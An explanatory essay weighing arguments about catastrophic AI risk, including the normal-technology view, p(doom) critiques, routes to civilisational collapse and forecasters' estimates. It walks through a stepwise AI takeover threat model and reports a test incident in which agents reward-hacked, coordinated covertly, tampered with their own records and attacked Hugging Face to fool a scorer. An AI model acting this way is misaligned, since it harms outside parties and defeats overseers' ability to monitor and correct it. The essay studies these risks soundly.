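Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit the power of AI systems, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear superintelligence concentrate instead on giving it the right goals, because they doubt that anyone could stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor would give each system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible where possible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. Simpler and more reliable AI systems could monitor the more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI in these ways to make up an increasing share of human work.

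Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary business practice will catch most dangerous systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will switch it off long before anyone lets it run a factory. This answers the worry about a machine that takes its orders too literally, but not the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a misaligned system to behave well until it is powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. They say that developers can look inside a system, and that better AI helps to detect deception as well as to practise it. But they admit that the value of looking inside depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in understanding it.

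Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far surpass people at the tasks that would matter most in a takeover. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, chance limits how well anyone can do these tasks, and people are already close to that limit. The prediction about persuasion is narrower than it sounds. They discount an experiment in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. An AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would therefore not disprove the prediction, but it would still worry anyone who relied on human guards.

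### Why a safe model is not enough

Suppose a criminal wants to break into a company's systems by email. He uses an AI model to collect public information about employees and write each of them a friendly, persuasive message. Neither task is malicious in itself, and the model lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing. If its developer makes it refuse such requests, honest marketers lose a useful tool. The better defences are email filters, browsers that block fraudulent sites, and staff who know what to look for.

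Narayanan and Kapoor generalised this point in a March 2024 essay, "AI safety is not a model property". According to *At a glance*, their list of their own essays, making a model that nobody can misuse is like "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". Training a model to refuse deters casual offenders, but Narayanan and Kapoor believe determined ones will always get around it.

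If this argument is right, a developer cannot prove that a model is safe before anyone knows who will use it and for what. That counts against safety-first development that requires certifying the model alone. It counts less against safety cases, which cover a stated use and can include the filters and the staff. The argument also applies better to misuse than to loss of control, because a system that copies itself to outside computers during training is dangerous before it has any customers.

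### Doubts about p(doom)

Many people in the AI debate state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will bring disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean extinction by disaster, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Yampolskiy has given 99.99 per cent, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton between 10 and 20 per cent.

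Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) that putting a probability on an AI catastrophe makes a guess look like a measurement. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Nobody has a comparable record or model of AI catastrophes, so forecasters have only their own judgement. The economist Tim Harford adds, in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), that the usual way to hold forecasters accountable is to set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work for forecasts of human extinction because nobody would be left to check them. He sees more promise in forecasting smaller disasters, because people can check those forecasts and may learn something from them about larger ones.

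Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Astronomers faced the same kind of uncertainty early in 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 because they did not yet know its path precisely. Further measurements settled the question. By contrast, no measurement today can show whether a nuclear war will start in the next decade.

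The distinction is a good reason to fund research but a weak reason to delay precautions. Astronomers could expect an answer years before the asteroid arrived, but nobody knows whether researchers will understand misalignment before it becomes dangerous. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, therefore argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people can't set speculative risks apart and then give them low priority.

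If the estimates are too unreliable to show that the risk is 10 per cent, they are also too unreliable to show that it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, whereas Häggström puts it on developers. He could answer that a company also imposes on others when it exposes them to a danger they reasonably fear.

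### "p(Doom) Is Stupid"

Two longtime critics of environmental alarmism make a blunter version of the case in *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), an essay in the Breakthrough Journal. They claim no expertise in computer science, but say that earlier arguments about climate change and nuclear power taught them to check each step on the way to a predicted catastrophe. Checked this way, they argue, new risks usually resemble old ones, and the remedies are less novel than either side supposes.

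People who see AI as a normal technology say that accounts of how it could cause extinction leave out steps or include odd ones. They complain, for example, that a RAND study rejected nuclear war as a route to extinction only because the world has too few working warheads, although such a war could kill billions. For them this proves that extinction is the wrong standard. A program can do terrible damage on someone's orders without having a will of its own, so they think governments should guard against catastrophes that people could cause with AI, including nuclear and biological attacks, whether or not anyone would survive them.

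They also call misalignment an incoherent idea. People describe a model as misaligned both when it obeys an instruction to make a biological weapon and when it disobeys and breaks into a website to find an answer. There is also no single human will for AI to be aligned with. Armies are building autonomous weapons to kill people, so even a rule against killing would be controversial.

The complaint is fair when people talk about aligning AI with "human values" as if everyone shared them. It is much weaker if alignment only means that a system does what its developers and users intend. Under that definition, making the weapon on request is misuse, at least if the developer never forbade it, while breaking into the website is misalignment. People with very different values can all object to a system that hides its actions from them.

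The Breakthrough writers make a better point when they say that no commercially released model with reasonable safeguards has shown clear signs of dangerous misalignment. They compare the frightening incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, to test flights that push an aircraft until something breaks. This record is reassuring about the products people can buy, but less so about a company's most capable models, which exist before their safeguards are finished. This is why Amodei wants rules for models that companies use only internally.

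### Learning by trial and error

Long before, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had argued that societies become safer by taking risks. In 1979, within days of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he wrote a letter, *Trial Without Error*, defending his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed the thesis into a theory.

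Wildavsky contrasts two ways of dealing with danger, anticipation and resilience. He defines anticipation, in a passage quoted by the blogger marhar (2007), as "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict and prevent harm. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. A government that bans a drug is practising anticipation, whereas a pharmaceutical industry that can invent drugs for new diseases is a source of resilience.

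He thinks resilience is usually better because people cannot foresee most dangers, and because they learn from small mistakes how to avoid large ones. If a rule forbids every trial that might go wrong, society loses both the product and what the trial would have taught. The rule may even make society less safe immediately. According to an overview on the website Contemporary Thinkers, he warned that if regulators ban a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may replace it with one that nobody knows much about. The think tank AEI (2024) used his argument against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, because the bill seemed to be based on the assumption that a government committee could choose the right safety measures.

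Nobody can learn from an unrecoverable collapse, but small trials may reveal the fault beforehand. Wildavsky's argument fails only where they don't. Suppose each small trial has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a fatal fault. After 20 trials, the chance that the fault remains hidden is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1 per cent. If each trial has only a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, that figure rises to about 82 per cent. If a system hides its faults until it is powerful, small trials have no chance of exposing them, however many are run.

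In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), Wildavsky and Sanford Weiner described the exception, a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. People would then have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". Wildavsky's theory therefore allows caution about superintelligence, though by his reasoning a ban would also give up any protection it might provide.

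### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer resilience, but they use the word more broadly than Wildavsky, to include preparation before harm occurs. They contrast it with nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The main objection to nonproliferation in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) is that the policy depends on a single barrier. Treaties have restrained the spread of nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is so hard to make. According to the paper, AI has no such bottleneck, and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the policy and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared. Restricting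 AI to a few models creates another weakness. If most software depends on them, a flaw in one affects everyone, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows.

They would help schools, hospitals and power companies use AI to find flaws in their own systems, and would pay experts to report flaws. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, since an attacker needs supplies, equipment and practical skill as well as information. The internet offers some precedent. Programs have been freely available for years that find software flaws far faster than people can, and they are now used mainly for defence. During the transition, however, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

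This hope depends on defence being possible without intolerable sacrifices. In Bostrom's story of a bomb made from glass and a battery, the cities are doomed because there is no bottleneck in making the bomb, and no amount of preparation would save them. Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that software defenders can keep up, because defenders can examine their own systems more thoroughly than attackers can. They have less evidence that defenders can keep up with new diseases.

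They accept that governments may sometimes need extraordinary measures, but they want stronger reasons for a measure the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. Amodei's proposed law would restrict people before harm occurs, but it would not bypass democratic procedure, because Congress would pass it. Whether it would burden people who are not directly responsible depends on the danger. If a terrorist misuses a model, the developer is at most indirectly responsible, but if the developer's own system escapes, nobody is more responsible than the developer.

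### Slow adoption, fast capability

By May 2026 the economy still looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor had expected. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepted that growth was average, that American unemployment was below 5 per cent and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. National averages can hide losses among some groups, such as people looking for their first job. In November the technology writer Lee Vinsel wrote in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

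In September, however, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "breathtaking leaps" within a year in AI's autonomy, hacking and ability to speed up AI research. Capabilities can advance quickly while adoption stays slow, because invention and diffusion are different stages. But slow diffusion is little evidence against dangers that don't depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this about misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to reorganise. The same applies to a misaligned system that escapes from a laboratory.

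Recursive self-improvement also needs AI to spread through only one industry, and most of the speed limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weak there. A frontier company is its own customer, it can test code quickly, and few regulators supervise its research. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up mostly by using its own AI suggests that adoption there has been fast. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on two case studies from August 2026, and concluded from them that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, but two cases are a small sample and the ability is changing rapidly. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, though he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

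We cannot tell from today's ordinary economic growth whether such a break is coming, because people who predict explosive growth also expect growth to stay ordinary until shortly before it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, this would not imply that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

Resilience also has a timing problem. Suppose hospitals and power companies need three years to secure their systems, and a new hacking capability reaches criminals six months after a frontier company develops and announces it. If the hospitals and power companies start work at the announcement, their systems are exposed for two and a half years. To be ready in time, they would have to start two and a half years before the capability existed, when people could only guess what it would be. Resilience on this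 scale requires some of the anticipation that Wildavsky distrusted. The timing problem also gives supporters of resilience a reason to want slower releases, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could help by giving defenders more time.

### What they share with the safety-first side

In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the safety movement that societies spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. In 2019, before COVID-19, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 influenza pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them.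 Voters seem to reward politicians for disaster relief rather than for preparation.

This record is also a problem for their own policy. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and companies to act together for years, and they admit that the American government is bad at this. Licensing a handful of AI companies would be far easier to administer.

Many of the proposals in "AI as Normal Technology" would suit someone who fears superintelligence. They include openness and incident reporting by AI companies, legal protection for whistleblowers and safety researchers, early warning systems, international cooperation and more research on risk. All of these would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be normal, and they would help people notice if the paper's forecast of slow change was failing.

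The clearest conflict is over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing them, cautiously, because this spreads the means of defence and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. They acknowledge that releasing them could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can recall a model once many people have downloaded it, so changing course could only prevent later releases.

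## How AI could bring down a civilisation, and how likely it is

Anyone arguing that AI could bring down civilisation has to show that it could do terrible harm, then explain how the harm would spread around the world, why nobody would stop it and why the survivors would not rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that each of these steps needs its own evidence. A worrying laboratory result may support the claim that AI could do terrible harm but have no bearing on whether survivors would rebuild.

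They separate three possible outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. People are permanently disempowered if they lose all real influence over the future and have no realistic way of regaining it, even if they stay alive and prosperous. Civilisation could remain intact in this outcome, as it could in Ord's dystopia.

A route to collapse is less likely the more steps it requires, but there are several routes. If four independent routes each had a 5 per cent chance of causing a collapse this century, the chance that at least one did would be about 19 per cent. A person can therefore find each route unlikely and still worry about the combined risk.

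### AI systems that seize control

The most discussed route is an AI takeover, which Paul Christiano described in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent the training with human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, later led safety work at the American government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military.

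His account, including the later steps that El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) summarises, runs roughly like this:

1. Training rewards high scores, so models learn to cheat, lie or manipulate people when that raises the score.
2. A company runs a very large number of copies of such a model and gives them tools.
3. The systems start to treat human interference as an obstacle and act to prevent it.
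4. They gain control of the company that runs them.
5. They spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, and their power snowballs.
6. People notice too late, or find that they cannot shut the systems down.

The first two steps have the most support. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet rely on the proposed fixes. Companies already run thousands of agents at once. Christiano expects that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

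The step from taking over one company to gaining much wider control has the least support. The system would still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and other companies and governments would have strong reasons to fight it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks many people disagree with Christiano about this step, though he finds it plausible himself. He also lists milder outcomes. The system might get its reward and stop seeking further control, or hold back because of the risk, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage.

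The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which considers AI the world's most pressing problem, argues in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that AI systems would have a better chance of gathering the resources to disempower people if companies and governments had already put them in crucial roles. If so, the slow spread of AI through the economy gives some protection now, but that protection will shrink as companies and governments adopt more of it.

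Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during an AI takeover, or soon afterwards if they could not keep their environment habitable, which could mean extinction or the collapse of civilisation. But the AI systems might also leave people alive and comfortable, and civilisation would then continue under AI systems that nobody could remove from power.

### The attack on Hugging Face

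The best evidence about the early steps comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises, about a third of which were accidentally impossible. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying whatever happened, so those that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. This account draws on OpenAI's report and an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

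OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that would have worked on every exercise. They then spent five days trying to ensure the scoring system would not catch them. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned hundreds of others to research teams, while others tampered with the records of their own activity, with partial success.

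About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they expected to find information that would help them fool the scorer. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took full control of one. On 12 July most of them stopped at the same moment, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, after agents in a separate test had gained administrator access to one of its own computing clusters.

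The attack did no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers. Christiano himself describes the harm from this and similar incidents as "very small-scale", in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. People were alarmed instead by the agents' behaviour. The agents already had a way to cheat and attacked another company to avoid detection. This is more troubling than looking for an answer key, which is what early commentary, such as Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, assumed OpenAI's system was doing.

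### Two readings of the attack

Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. If the much more capable systems of 2028 had the same fault, he thinks there is a reasonable chance that people would permanently lose control.

The two critics in the Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They say that training rewarded any cheating that went undetected, which taught the agents to cheat and cover it up. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, isolated them poorly, and deliberately switched off safeguards that its commercial products have. The agents used tactics that human hackers have used for decades, as one would expect from systems that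 learned from human writing.

These explanations of the attack are more alike than they sound. Christiano also blames training that rewards high scores, and his argument does not depend on the agents being conscious or having a will of their own. A system that does whatever raises its score can be dangerous whether or not it wants anything. The main disagreement is about what will happen next. If the behaviour came from the unusual conditions of the test, better tests and ordinary safeguards should get rid of it. If it came from the way companies train their models, it should get worse as the models become more capable.

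Researchers could look for evidence that would separate the two:

- They could give more capable models tasks that are possible, with the usual safeguards switched on. The Breakthrough reading predicts that attacks of this kind would almost disappear.
- They could stop rewarding undetected cheating during training, then test the models in unfamiliar settings. Christiano's reading would gain support if the cheating survived in a form that was harder to detect.
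- They could watch what agents do once they have secured a high score. Agents that went on to obstruct the people supervising them, when the task did not require it, would supply one of the escalations that were missing in July.

The record so far is mixed. 80,000 Hours reports that in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies, which it attributed to an outside evaluator's mistake in setting up the tests. The tests were too different to compare these rates. None of the cases involved a commercial product with its normal safeguards, so they do not refute the Breakthrough argument.

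The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems is the part of the July episode that most resembles a takeover. It is also the part outsiders know least about, because the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover it. An independent account of it would be more useful to this argument than a report of another small incident.

### Attacks that people carry out with AI

People could also cause a catastrophe by misusing AI, for example to make a biological weapon. A group would have to want mass death, get help from a capable model, obtain materials and laboratory skill, and produce and release a dangerous pathogen before anyone intervened. The disease would then have to spread faster than vaccines and quarantine could contain it. To cause a collapse, it would also have to keep so many people away from farms, ports and power stations that most countries stopped functioning for a long time.

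A lack of practical skill has been a barrier to making biological weapons. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make them in the early 1990s and failed, despite having money and trained scientists. AI might supply some of what the sect lacked. 80,000 Hours notes that even a model good only at biology could make such weapons easier to develop.

Even so, the step from a terrible pandemic to a lasting collapse is the least supported. Ord notes in *The Precipice* that Europe lost between a quarter and a half of its people in the Black Death, yet its civilisation survived. Modern societies have better medicine but depend more on specialists and distant supplies, so they could be more or less resilient than medieval Europe. The most likely result of a successful attack is a global catastrophe from which the world recovers. Collapse is possible, and extinction would require one or more diseases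 that reached almost everyone.

An attack on computer systems would spread differently. In a May 2026 post reprinted by DebateUS's *AI Daily*, staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that AI strengthens attackers. Banks share digital infrastructure, so extreme losses at some of them could cause a shortage of funding, raise doubts about whether others were solvent and disrupt wider markets. Governments have experience of ending financial crises like this. Buildings, machines and knowledge would survive, so recovery would be much easier than after a war.

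### War and failures that spread

A computer failure could cause a collapse only if it spread from one essential service to another. Power stations need communications, water pumps need power, and hospitals and food suppliers need power, water and communications. If many of these services relied on the same AI model, the shared weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about, they could also fail at the same time. The failure would then have to last until stocks of food, fuel and medicine ran out on several continents.

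This scenario is doubtful mainly because the failure may not last long enough to cause collapse. Engineers usually restore power within days or weeks, and countries use different equipment. An attacker who kept striking during repairs, or a failure that destroyed equipment that takes years to replace, would be more dangerous than a single accident. Without something like that, the most likely outcome is a severe setback rather than collapse.

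AI could also contribute to a major war, for example by giving commanders a false warning or by making a first strike look attractive. War would follow only if leaders then misread the situation, escalated and failed to stop. RAND, an American research organisation, examined six ways AI could cause a major war and concluded that none was likely to trigger one directly. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons deter aggression, and institutions and human oversight reduce the risk further.

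The step from crisis to all-out war is therefore the least supported, but this is reassuring only if people have time to think. In past crises they had hours or days. A government that handed more decisions to AI to react faster would give up some of the restraint that RAND's argument relies on. In a separate assessment of six global threats, RAND's researchers found that the overall risk of catastrophe has been rising and will probably rise further over the next decade.

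Of all these routes, nuclear war has the clearest connection to collapse, because it would destroy cities, industry and governments together.

### Losing influence slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a route to collapse without an attack or sudden failure. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to take account of what people want.

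The sequence begins with sensible decisions. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because the drafts are better. As people earn less and make fewer decisions, they have less power to change course later. Institutions also affect one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can lobby a government that no longer needs workers' taxes. Eventually people cannot take back control, even though nobody decided to take it from them.

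States that depend on oil revenue are a partial analogy. Their governments need less money from citizens and are often less responsive to them. But these states vary widely, and Norway has remained a democracy despite having plenty of oil.

The claim that disempowerment would be permanent is the hardest step to support. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people could delegate much to AI and still keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the systems and institutions that can change the arrangement. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why voters, owners and courts would all fail to use those powers while they still had them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that whoever slows down loses ground to competitors, which is plausible for one company or country but less plausible for all of them acting together.

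This route might never involve a collapse, because production could rise while human influence fell. The result would be an existential catastrophe only if the loss of influence was permanent. The route could end in mass death if institutions that no longer needed people also stopped providing for them.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Many people arguing about AI jump straight to extinction, so RAND researchers examined in 2025 whether AI could cause it. They tried to rule out each of three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real to him than AI doom.

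RAND ruled out only nuclear war, because there are too few warheads. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND worried more about pathogens than climate change, and lists climate change among the unlikely routes. The Breakthrough writers report that RAND found the climate scenario plausible, because AI might produce huge quantities of very powerful greenhouse gases undetected. Both accounts can be right if the scenario is possible but very difficult. The Breakthrough writers object that an AI able to take over that much industry in secret could also build more warheads, which is a fair criticism of treating the scenarios so differently.

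Extinction is hard to cause because people are numerous and widely scattered. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. RAND also found that AI could cause large-scale devastation only if someone programmed it to do so, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

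The RAND study has two limits. Its researchers could rule out only the methods they thought of, and a system far more intelligent than they are might think of others. They also asked about extinction, but civilisation could collapse with far fewer deaths. A nuclear war that killed 2 billion people would leave 6 billion alive, so RAND would not count it as extinction. It would still pass Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, about 1.2 billion deaths, and it might bring down organised society in most of the world.

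### Whether people would rebuild

History gives some reason to hope that civilisation would recover from a collapse. Farming and states arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people who lost them would eventually develop them again. Europe recovered from the Black Death, and large states formed again in many places where earlier ones had fallen.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who studies the fall of past societies, argues that ordinary people were often no worse off after a state collapsed, because they could still farm, herd or forage. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse because few people now know how to feed themselves, countries depend on one another for essential goods, and survivors would live among weapons that earlier societies did not have.

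Earlier collapses were also regional. When the Western Roman Empire fell, the eastern empire survived, and scholars there and in the Islamic world preserved knowledge that western Europe later recovered. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have no unaffected neighbour to learn from or trade with. They would have libraries and plenty of scrap metal, but the most accessible coal and oil has already been extracted.

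History is least helpful for judging whether a civilisation could recover from an AI takeover. Plagues end and invaders settle down, so survivors can rebuild. AI systems that had seized control might remain and prevent anyone from rebuilding. Recovery looks fairly likely after a pandemic or an infrastructure failure, less certain after a nuclear war, and doubtful after a takeover.

### What forecasters have said

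In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a tournament in 2022 for 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events over months or a few years. Participants exchanged arguments for several months. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000, and how likely it was to kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

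Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the limits of AI safety measures, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hinton said that 10 per cent was not an unreasonable estimate. The AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible way for humanity to go extinct soon, though he thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks and biological weapons. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) records that in July 2025 Hinton himself put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20 per cent.

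| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% (median) |
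| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% (median) |
| Hinton | 2025 | Catastrophic harm within 20 years | 20% |
| Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | Over 10% |
| Christiano | 2026 | AI takeover if people build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |

Christiano compares the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip, but only if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes they won't, and that the real chance is therefore much lower. He calls any such number subjective, for much the same reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor give. El Diario de Sonora left out the condition and presented the coin flip as his forecast for the next few years.

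In his podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, as Mowshowitz relates, Christiano also put the risk of losing control in the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and "significantly more" than 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. A one-in-three chance followed by a 50 per cent chance comes to about 17 per cent, so the figures are at least consistent, although he did not derive them that way.

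His most dramatic claim was that most people in the lecture hall were more likely to die from an AI accident than from any other cause. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. If AI had a 20 per cent chance of killing each of them, cancer would account for about a quarter of the remaining 80 per cent, which is also 20 per cent. His claim therefore implies that the risk from AI is at least about 20 per cent. This is a stronger claim than saying there is a high risk of AI takeover, because people might survive a takeover.

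### Why the numbers differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which outcome each estimate covers, since not every takeover would kill people and not every catastrophe would cause extinction. In the tournament, superforecasters thought the death of a tenth of humanity was more than five times as likely as extinction, and the specialists thought it was four times as likely. None of the questions in the table is about collapse. If one counts only collapses that involve mass death, collapse is probably more likely than extinction but less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity.

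The wording of a question also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked a different group of their respondents about extinction or disempowerment resulting from people's inability to control AI. This event is narrower, so it cannot be more probable than the same outcome from any cause, yet the median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broader question. Since phrasing can produce a difference of this size, the gap between 5 and 10 per cent is a poor basis for policy.

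But definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Hubinger gives a higher probability of extinction within ten years than the tournament's AI specialists gave for the rest of the century. Some of that gap may come from timing, because the tournament ended before ChatGPT appeared. Christiano's views have also changed quickly. Patel's 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, reported a 15 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2040. The thresholds are not identical, but his estimate of one chance in three within a year is a very different outlook.

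Self-selection can also skew the estimates, because someone who thinks AI will probably be harmless is less likely to spend a career on its dangers or answer a long survey about them. Superforecasters have a better record, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a few years. In a September 2026 YouGov poll, half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, but the poll measured their concern, not how likely they thought it was.

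The estimates still show that belief in a substantial risk is not a fringe opinion among people who know the technology, and they make it hard to defend a policy that works only if the risk is zero. But a government cannot use them to determine whether the risk is 2 or 20 per cent, so a policy that would be right at one figure and wrong at the other needs further argument.

### What optimists have to believe

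People who expect humanity to survive powerful AI also rely on predictions. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Anyone who rejects the conclusion that AI will destroy humanity has to expect one of these premises to fail, and the paper describes four main ways that could happen.

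| Survival story | What goes right | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Science never produces AI powerful enough to destroy humanity | Capabilities keep rising, and large numbers of human-level systems might be enough |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each developer gains by continuing, and the ban has to last |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have no reason to destroy people | People and AI compete for resources and control |
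| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks accumulate, and human supervisors make mistakes |

They treat the stories as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the chances that each layer works, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is

$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4).$$

Someone who gives every layer a 50 per cent chance arrives at about 6 per cent. At 10 per cent for each layer the result is 66 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is one in ten thousand. Modest differences about each layer therefore become enormous differences about the outcome. This also helps to explain the spread in the surveys. (One of the paper's own ranges contains a slip. If each layer has between a 5 and a 25 per cent chance of working, the risk lies between 32 and 81 per cent, not between 24 and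 81.)

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent. Suppose an optimist is 80 per cent confident that science or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, she must also be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight would work if AI became that powerful. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent implies that each of these four layers (science, a ban, alignment and oversight) would work about three times out of four, if all are equally reliable.

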